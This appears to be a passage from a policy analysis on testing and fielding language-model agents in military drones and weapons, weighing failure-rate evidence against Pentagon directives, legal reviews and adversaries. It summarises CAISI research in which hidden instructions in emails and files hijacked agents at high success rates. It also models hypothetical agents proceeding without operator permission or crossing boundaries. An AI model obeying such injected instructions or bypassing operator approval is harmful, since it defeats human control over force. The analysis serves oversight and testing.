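An agent can meet these conditions without behaving the same way on every run. "Function as anticipated" requires predictability, which an agent can provide if testers know the limits within which its actions vary. The invented aircraft could search the road first on one flight and the woods first on the next, as long as it stayed in its area and asked for permission. The third condition concerns the rate of failures, and the directive's glossary defines minimizing them as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, which need not be the lowest possible.

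The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It directs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds, and ties the standard of testing to the harm an unintended engagement could do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. That criticism is fair, but the directive does require testers to check that a weapon's AI is robust.

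The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depend on what the designers intended, which is a problem when an agent's behavior varies between runs. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones do not. Suppose an operator selects one truck, and the agent strikes a different one on one flight in fifty. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, because its designers intended it to strike only the selected truck. The wrong strike counts as an unintended engagement, which testers should look for, but its frequency doesn't determine whether senior officials review the weapon.

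How the order describes the target also matters. Scout AI's example, an order to destroy a blue truck at a stated place, picks out an individual target. An order to destroy any rocket launcher in the area would pick out neither an individual target nor a specific target group, because the directive does not count a type of vehicle as such a group. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the difficulty to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

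### Operating states

The Department of Defense's directive also covers changes made after the initial operational test. Testers have to identify any new operating state, meaning a new value of the variables that describe the system's status. The Pentagon's test director can then order more tests of the weapon's behavior in that state. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between states, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

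This works well for an older mission program, because an engineer can list its states, such as takeoff, search and return, and mark which can follow which. But an agent's next decision depends on all the text its model has received so far. If each different text counted as a separate state, almost every flight would reach new states, so testers would have to use broad ones instead, such as searching, waiting for permission and returning.

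Broad states can hide a change in how often something happens. Suppose the invented agent is waiting for permission and has a 0.1% chance at each decision of going ahead without it. If the operator's answer takes 20 decisions to arrive, the agent goes ahead without permission on 2.0% of flights (1 − 0.999²⁰). A new prompt raises the chance at each decision to 0.2%, and the share of flights to 3.9%. The states and possible transitions are the same as before, so the change would appear in a matrix of transition probabilities but not in one that records only which transitions are possible. The directive's definition could fit either matrix.

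Another clause requires appropriate testing of any change, to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. That requirement would cover the new prompt, but the testers would need about 1,200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be easier to have ordinary software block the command until the operator's permission arrives, and to test that software.

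The directive also requires evidence, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Testers may need new runs after every correction. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the section on testing.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon must also review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum aims to speed up the adoption of AI and to field systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". An agent could have all three qualities without behaving exactly the same way on every run.

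Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about the pace, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

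### The manual that leaves out generative AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "launcher". It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A language model is generative AI, so the manual doesn't cover the agents in Scout AI's demonstration or in the invented mission.

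Such a weapon must still be tested despite the exclusion, because the directive and the law on operational testing apply. A program office therefore has to test the agent without the detailed procedures it would have for an image classifier. The December 2024 edition provides for an update once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature, so a later edition could include them.

Even without the exclusion, the manual's main passage on randomness would not cover run-to-run divergence. The passage requires test planners to consider stochastic behavior, but it describes only how repeated training on the same data can produce different models. For example, an engineer who trains a classifier twice may find that one version mistakes fuel trucks for launchers more often than the other. Testers can deal with this by testing the exact version that will go on the aircraft, but run-to-run divergence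 occurs even when the version stays the same.

The glossary is more useful. It defines "stochastic" as having a random distribution or pattern that people can analyze statistically but may not be able to predict precisely, which describes an agent well. Other parts of the manual, read as if they applied to agents, would help in some places and mislead in others:

| What the manual contains | How it would work for an agent |
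|---|---|
| A measure of how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones | Well, because testers can only estimate a frequency from many runs |
| Independent test data that developers never see | Well, if testers withhold whole scenarios, because an agent's later inputs depend on its own actions |
| Attention to the effects of compressing or converting a model for other hardware | Well, because lower precision changes the token probabilities |
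| A definition of "reliable" that includes "consistent and accurate outputs" | Unclear, because "consistent" could mean identical outputs or outputs of steady quality |
| Differential testing, which treats inconsistent outputs from similar implementations as signs of a fault | Badly, because two copies of the same agent can differ when neither has a fault |

Differential testing could still work if testers compared frequencies. If one copy of the hypothetical agent starts with the road on 62% of 200 flights and another does so on 40%, the difference is probably not due to chance.

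### Can the user predict the system?

The Department of Defense's manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected performance. Testers must also evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. These requirements are closer to what a commander needs than a demand for identical runs would be, but the manual does not explain how to measure these abilities.

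A tester can measure how well an operator predicts an agent's actions by stopping a simulated mission, asking the operator for the probability of a particular next action, and then letting the agent continue. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

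The invented agent starts with the road on 62% of flights. An operator who forecasts 62% every time will average a score of 0.24, hardly better than someone who always answers 50%. An operator who forecasts the road with 100% certainty every time will average 0.38. But if the agent requests permission on 98% of flights, a forecast of 98% averages 0.02. The operator can't predict the route but can predict the request fairly well, so the tester should report the two separately.

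### Advice in the 2025 guidebooks

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks on AI-enabled and autonomous systems suit agents better than the manual does. They recommend statistical test design, quantified risk and task-based certification. Quantifying risk would show a decision-maker the 2.4% upper limit on departures from the invented search area, which a report marked "pass" would omit. As discussed earlier, the autonomy guidebook also warns against repeating identical conditions, which discourages testers from using all their runs on one scenario.

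Task-based certification means approving a system for particular tasks, much as a pilot qualifies for particular types of flying. Testers might certify the invented agent to search and report and do nothing further, which would reduce how many behaviors they have to measure. This approach works only if the agent keeps to its certified tasks on every run, so testers need either evidence of how often it strays or software that prevents it from straying.

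### A new model within 30 days

Under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, the department should adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release. The strategy also creates a board that can waive test requirements. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the strategy as an effort to prioritize speed. The board can't waive operational tests for major weapon programs, because an act of Congress requires them, but requirements that exist only in the Pentagon's own rules have less protection.

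After a weapon's model changes, the old counts of successes and violations no longer describe the weapon, but testers can reuse the scenarios, the simulator, the list of forbidden events and the scoring program. They might also give the old results some weight, for example by counting each old run as a tenth of a new one, so that 299 clean runs with the old model would count as about 30 with the new one. But they would need runs of the new model to find out whether a tenth was reasonable.

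Thirty days is enough for many simulated missions but few real ones. At 100 seconds per mission, one copy of the invented agent could fly about 25,900 simulated missions in 30 days. The team could make 84 real flights in the 21 working days, at four a day. If none failed, the team could rule out a failure rate above 3.5%. It would also need some of those flights to check the simulator.

The department can adopt a new model in one part of its work without installing it in every weapon. A program could keep the tested model until its successor has passed the same tests. The June memorandum might make this easier for rented models because, according to Small Wars Journal, it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

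The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has called for a reproducible evaluation harness. A harness is the software that runs an agent through test scenarios and scores the results. A reproducible one lets a second team rerun the same test with the same settings and scoring, which would make testing each new model much quicker.

This does not make the agent repeatable. If the invented agent succeeds on 76% of flights and two teams each run it 100 times with fresh seeds, their success rates could easily differ by 10 points. The teams need shared seeds to check the harness and fresh seeds to check the agent.

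### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths. Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly is a greater national security risk than imperfect alignment, where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April, which states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

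The argument for speed is stronger when the question is average performance than when it is a rare and terrible failure. Suppose a base faces 100 attacking drones a month, its present defenses stop 50, and a new system would stop 80. If testers hold the new system back for three months, 90 more drones get through. About 40 trials of each system would usually be enough to show that the new one is better, but showing that it fires on friendly aircraft less than once in 1,000 engagements would take nearly 3,000 runs without such an error.

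Hegseth has applied this reasoning to defenses against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his September 28 memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approving officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A military service must use existing test results and may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

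Sharing results makes sense for an agent whose behavior varies. If three services each have 100 clean runs of the same configuration in comparable conditions, together they can support a limit of 1%, which none of them could support alone. New runs by a second service would add more evidence than its review of the same records. Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult, because altering a few words in a prompt may look minor but can change how often an agent takes each route.

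In December 2025, GAO found that problems discovered during testing had contributed to delays in weapon programs, and it recommended involving testers earlier. Doing so would save more time than skipping tests, because a fault that testers miss is still in the weapon when soldiers receive it.

### What auditors found in 2026

The GAO report of October 14, 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy and to speed up their adoption. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. The auditors examined uses that included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

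The auditors surveyed officials about ten projects. KJZZ reports that six had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten of 378 is a small sample. Still, the answers about monitoring matter for run-to-run divergence, because a failure too rare to appear in the test flights may well appear in service, and someone has to be monitoring the system to catch it.

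The office responsible for the policy is understaffed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February, and 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete as of April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's duties and meeting schedule and address the staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed but, according to KJZZ, had not made the changes by October 22.

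Independent testers also have limited capacity. Many new weapons use a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon's operational test office had only 15 of about 110 programs on this route on its oversight list. The others may still have had tests, but without that office's independent oversight.

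Responsibility for testing autonomous systems may move as well. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 30 plan for a new autonomous warfare command and an acquisition process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. It lists one joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these functions could give testers better access to realistic missions, but it would also put them under commanders who are waiting for the weapon.

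### British rules and legal reviews

The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules for what it calls dependable AI in a 2024 document, JSP 936. The rules put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. One of these principles, reliability, requires a system to perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry has to keep testing the system and reviewing the limits. Like the American phrase "function as anticipated", this calls for predictability. A limit can apply to a rate, such as wrong reports per hundred flights, so an agent would not have to follow the same route every time.

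Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Department of Defense's directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The reviewer has to consider predictability because of the rules that apply in the review, although Article 36 itself mentions neither predictable nor reproducible effects. Article 51 of the same protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the weapon will do in the conditions where commanders expect to use it. For an agent, that includes how often it chooses a wrong target, and under what conditions.

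There may be little time to collect this information. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the American counter-drone memorandum, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the required information. At four flights a day, the invented aircraft could make only 40 flights in that time, so the reviewer would have to rely mainly on runs the testers had already made.

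## Whether a distribution can justify fielding a weapon

Suppose the testers flew the right scenarios often enough, and the official who has to approve the weapon receives a list of rates, with an upper limit for each failure that never occurred. The official still has to decide whether rates are a good enough reason to field it. The argument that they are is short:

1. Militaries already accept weapons on probabilities.
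2. In stated conditions, an agent's actions have probabilities too, and testers can estimate them.
3. A military can therefore accept an agent on the same footing.

The first premise is easy to establish. The second is true of scenarios like those the testers flew, but most of the objections concern other kinds of scenarios.

### The scatter of a bomb

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates. Engineers express its accuracy as a circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the bombs land. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* gives a CEP of 5 meters or less when the bomb receives GPS signals and 30 meters or less when it doesn't.

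Bombs of the same type are expected to vary in where they land. Before the JDAM was certified on the B-2 bomber in 1997, 22 test weapons achieved a CEP of 10.3 meters against a requirement of 13 meters, according to Defense Industry Daily's *JDAM*. In more than 450 drops over the next two years, the kit was 95% reliable, so about one in twenty failed in some way. Boeing, the manufacturer, now claims a CEP below 1.7 meters in its *JDAM product card*, but still puts reliability only at "greater than 95 percent". A defender of agents can fairly ask why a military that fields such a bomb should reject an agent because two of its flights differed.

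One answer is that a bomb's misses follow a pattern. If the errors along and across the line of flight are independent, equally large and bell-shaped, the chance that a bomb lands more than a distance r from the aim point is

P(miss > r) = (1/2)^((r / CEP)²)

With a CEP of 5 meters, about 6% of bombs land more than 10 meters away and 0.2% more than 15 meters. The CEP alone gives the odds of every miss distance, including distances no tester has seen, so testers can learn a lot from a few drops. If the misses of the 22 test bombs were distributed this way, the tests showed with 95% confidence that the true CEP was below about 12.5 meters, which met the requirement. Twenty-two flights on which an agent never left its search area would only rule out a departure rate above about 13%, and would reveal nothing about its other possible mistakes.

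The curve leaves out bombs whose kits fail, and it applies only after somebody has chosen the coordinates. In May 1999, a JDAM hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) reports that the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, and attributes the mistake to faulty maps and a review that missed the error. The coordinates were off by hundreds of meters, far more than the bomb's scatter, which was a matter of meters. An agent that picks its own target takes over the choice of coordinates, which a CEP doesn't describe.

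### The variability of trained crews

People who choose targets also vary, so they are a better comparison for the acceptance argument. Mary Cummings, the robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot who wrote the 2019 article, describes how American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

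No military can list everything a pilot might do, and two crews would probably search the invented area by different routes. Militaries still let pilots fly after training and a limited number of check flights. If open-ended behavior were enough to disqualify an agent, it would also disqualify pilots.

Cummings proposed in Technology and Society that an autonomous weapon for moving targets should have to be proven significantly better than humans in similar circumstances at identifying the target, reacting to events and following the rules of engagement. She argued that if a weapon ever met this standard, militaries would be obliged to use it.

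Meeting this standard would take a lot of testing. The accidents show that crews make terrible mistakes, but not how often, so testers would have to put crews and agents through the same scenarios. If crews sent a wrong report on 4% of searches and the agent on 2%, testers would need about 1,140 flights from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the nearest published comparison, the simulated drone missions described earlier, people succeeded more than twice as often as the best model, although the models had no special training for the job.

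Crews and agents with equal error rates would still differ in ways those rates don't show. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that militaries rely on human training and common sense to prevent many failures. With a machine, testers have to check for those failures explicitly. Machines with the same design and training can also fail in the same way at the same time. If one copy of the invented agent mistakes a certain kind of shed for a launcher, fifty copies may make the same mistake on the same day.

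### Open-ended behavior

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, says the normal sequence of tests can't cover every decision an autonomous system might face, so developers and commanders need some other basis for relying on it. In a study written at the institute, Sparrow and colleagues go further, arguing that there are so many combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions that testers can't try "even a representative sample" of them.

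Random sampling can deal with a large number of combinations, just as a pollster can estimate the opinions of 300 million people from a random sample of 1,000. But Sparrow and colleagues also argue that testers probably don't know the distribution they should sample from, even when there is no enemy. This objection is harder to answer, because testers have no list of future missions comparable to the pollster's list of voters.

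Suppose the invented agent sends a wrong report on 1% of flights in the kinds of places where testers have flown it. If 5% of real missions happen in places unlike any of these, and the agent is wrong half the time there, it will send a wrong report on about 3.5% of all real missions. Testers could not discover this by running more flights in the familiar kinds of places.

Sparrow and colleagues don't conclude that such systems can never be fielded. Militaries field explosives after analyses have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, which is far too low to confirm by testing. They rely instead on an assurance argument, a structured case that combines all available evidence. For example, if an accidental explosion requires three safety devices to fail, and each fails one time in 100 independently of the others, the chance of an explosion is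 one in a million. A few hundred tests of each device can support that claim.

An engineer can't take a language model apart in this way. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) warn in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that testers can't infer how a black-box system will behave in scenarios they haven't tried. But the engineer can put ordinary software around the model. Suppose the invented agent orders the aircraft across the boundary on 0.5% of flights, and a separate program blocks all but one in 10,000 of those orders. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft leaves the area on one flight in two million. The failures aren't independent if the agent and the blocking program both get their position from GPS and an enemy is interfering with the signal.

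Testers can also make a narrower claim than "the agent behaves acceptably," which covers everything the agent might do. For example, a few hundred runs can support the claim that "the aircraft leaves its area on fewer than 1% of daytime flights over farmland," which covers one event under specific conditions. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US government, also calls for approval by specific use, based on statistical scores.

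Narrow claims can miss the failure that matters because nobody thought to name it. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes how this happened with self-driving cars in California. In 50% of their crashes in 2023, another vehicle ran into a self-driving car that had probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. Developers had anticipated neither problem. Missed obstacles and bad plans, which they had anticipated, accounted for the other 17%. These figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates, so they don't show how dangerous the cars were.

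Porter and colleagues suggest dealing with this after fielding, the way hospitals train new doctors. The military would first field the least risky capability, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with riskier ones. If the records are good, the system gets more freedom and less supervision. A hypothetical fleet of fifty aircraft, each flying once a day, would make 3,000 flights in two months, about as many as the test team could make in three years.

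This is probably the best answer to the problem of unknown conditions, since the missions are real. Supervisors can compare the moment when the agent would have fired with what a person decided, but they can't see what the agent would have done next, because the strike never took place. And once the agent is allowed to fire, monitoring will reveal a fatal mistake only after it has happened.

### An enemy who studies the agent

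Unlike the weather, an enemy will try to fool an agent. Enemies interfere with munitions too, and jamming can raise the JDAM's CEP from 5 meters to 30. The Air Force can measure that effect in advance and publish a second CEP. An enemy trying to mislead an agent, however, can choose among many kinds of interference and look for the one that works best.

In the 200 invented flights, nearly all the wrong reports came from flights that started with the road. An enemy who noticed this could leave fresh tire tracks to draw the aircraft to the road and park more trucks there. The overall rate of 5.5% would no longer apply, even though the agent had not changed.

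The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured how much a determined attacker can change such a rate. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, attackers hid instructions in emails, files and other data that an office agent would read. The agent used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used while developing it. The 11% rate was correct for the known attacks, but a serious opponent would not have used them.

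Run-to-run variation also helps an attacker, who can repeat an attack that failed. CAISI took five harmful tasks, on which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate, counting an attack as successful if any attempt worked, rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, practically every attack would have worked at least once, so some must have been much harder than others. An enemy on the ground may also get many attempts, one for each aircraft that passes over.

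Newer models have the same weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, though some models were hijacked far more often than others. These agents used software tools and wrote code. An aircraft that reads no email gives an attacker fewer ways in, but it still has to process whatever the enemy puts in front of its camera.

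Testers can play the enemy themselves. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly opponents find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can respond. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers common simulation tools, which could include shared models of adversaries. Both ideas would make the rates more realistic, but a rate measured against this year's attacks may be wrong next year.

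Variation can also help the agent. An enemy who knows that the aircraft always searches the road first can put decoys there and hide the launcher in the woods. If the aircraft searches the woods first 38% of the time, the enemy has to prepare for both. A repeatable agent would be easier to trap, especially if the enemy had captured a copy and could rehearse against it.

None of this fully restores the second premise. Test frequencies describe what the agent does when conditions arise as they did in the tests, but in combat the enemy chooses some of the conditions. The tester therefore needs to know the worst failure rate the enemy can bring about, which is much harder to find than an average.

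### One attack and the average of many

One objection to fielding a weapon based on a distribution of outcomes is that a commander can't know from a low error rate over thousands of missions whether a particular mission will go wrong. The law of armed conflict applies to each attack, and it requires constant care to spare civilians. *Machine Learning Weapons* (Hua 2020), a law-journal article, discusses unpredictable weapons in connection with this duty and the related duties of precaution.

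Taken literally, that would rule out the JDAM as well, since nobody knows beforehand which bomb will be the one in twenty that fails. The law doesn't require such knowledge. Under its proportionality rule, an attacker must weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate, and an expectation can be based on a probability.

But the probability has to apply to the conditions the commander faces. Suppose an armed version of the invented agent strikes the wrong vehicle on 1% of missions overall. Almost all of these errors happen on roads with buses, which are present on one mission in ten, so the rate there is about 10%. A commander who can see buses on the road and relies on the 1% figure would underestimate the risk about tenfold. This is a good reason for testers to report separate rates for conditions that a commander can recognize. If they never flew the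 agent near buses, the commander has no error rate for those roads and should not use one measured elsewhere.

The commander can also check where a bomb might land more easily than where an armed agent might make a mistake. With a CEP of 5 meters, the commander can draw a circle with a radius of 20 meters on a map and find out who is inside it. By the formula for a bomb's scatter, only one working bomb in about 65,000 would land outside. The armed agent's mistake could happen anywhere in its 90 square kilometers. A narrower mission reduces this problem. If software keeps the aircraft and its weapon inside one square kilometer that reconnaissance has found empty of civilians, the commander can again inspect the area where a mistake could happen. The ethics paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that unpredictability does not necessarily rule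 out morally acceptable use under restricted conditions.

### Fixing the plan before takeoff

A developer can also change when the agent makes its choices. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, describe a drone controller that asks the language model for the whole plan at once:

1. The model receives the order, the state of the drone and a list of detected objects with their positions.
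2. In a single call, it writes a short explanation and an ordered list of commands, such as "take off to 5 meters" and "move forward 3 meters". Each command must be of a fixed type.
3. An ordinary program carries out the commands in order, without asking the model again.
4. Before each movement, a separate program checks the altitude and the distance from the takeoff point. It corrects an altitude outside the permitted band and cancels any command that would take the drone beyond its boundary.
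5. If a command fails, the model receives fresh information and writes a new plan. The number of new plans is limited.

If a controller calls the model once instead of 50 times, two runs have 49 fewer chances to diverge. The single output contains an entire plan, so it can vary in more ways, but all of that variation arises before takeoff, when a person can still read the plan.

This partly answers the objection about the single attack. If the invented agent worked this way, its plans would still start with the road 62% of the time, but the commander would see the plan for today and could approve it, reject it or ask for another.

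The evidence for the design is still thin. Uysal and colleagues tested it only in simulation, on 108 orders, 8 of them unsafe. They set out to observe its behavior and published no success rate. Orders with explicit distances and positions produced the most reliable plans. In missions with several steps, an undetected failure could spoil the steps that followed. They also call the design brittle when a target moves or an obstacle appears after planning.

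A fixed plan is a serious limitation when hunting a mobile launcher. If the crew drives away at minute 25, the aircraft keeps searching the woods. Letting the agent replan more often would help it follow the launcher but would also bring back the divergence between runs. The boundary check is also limited, since it would approve a flight to the wrong truck if that truck was inside the boundary.

### Advice, movement, search and force

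How much a distribution can justify depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

Using a distribution to justify fielding an agent is easiest when the agent advises a person who has time to think, because an officer can ask it the same question five times and see how far the answers differ. Even this use is controversial. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 position paper, Cummings argues that generative AI is not ready for weapons even as an assistant, and should be kept out of them until researchers can predict when it will make things up. She overstates part of her case. Many of her error rates come from GPT-4, and she writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, which deterministic inference disproves. But she also warns that people under time pressure tend to follow a machine's recommendation without question. Better models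 would not remove that risk, so an agent that gives an operator ten seconds to agree is partly making the decision.

Movement is a good candidate for acceptance based on failure rates, provided that ordinary software enforces the boundary, the altitude and the fuel reserve. Tests can then measure how often that software has to override the agent. A failure usually means the loss of an aircraft, but the consequences can be much worse if the aircraft crashes on a house or crosses a border.

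A distribution is the natural measure for search. Militaries already use sensors that miss things, and a commander can plan around an agent that finds 76% of launchers, for instance by sending a second aircraft. Wrong reports need a stricter limit than misses, because each one is also advice about what to attack.

There are also precedents for letting machines release force. The Navy's Close-In Weapon System, the Army's Patriot and some anti-ship mines can engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them, according to the Hoover Institution (2025), but they contain no AI in the modern sense. Cummings's 2019 example is the Tomahawk missile, which flies by itself to a fixed, well-mapped target that people have chosen in advance. These weapons make far fewer choices than an agent ordered to find and destroy a launcher. They support the acceptance argument for narrow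 tasks, which seldom need a language model.

Most people who have studied this closely oppose relying on test rates now for an agent that chooses its own target. Cummings opposes an outright ban on AI in weapons and wants much better testing, including on physical ranges, but she calls generative and agentic AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* would prohibit weapons that operate with no human in or on the loop but allow some that a person supervises. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill also addresses lethal weapons without human involvement, and the summary in her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) describes human accountability as central to military command. The concern about accountability would remain even if the agent's error rate were lower than a crew's.

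A developer could still use an agent on an armed aircraft without letting it decide when to fire. An operator approves one target at one position, the agent plans the flight there, and a separate program releases the weapon only if the position and the target's appearance match the approval. If the agent heads for another truck on one flight in fifty, the program does not release the weapon. The arrangement depends on how well the program recognizes the target, which testers can measure much as they do for other target-recognition systems. The arrangement would be useless against a launcher that has moved since the operator approved the strike.
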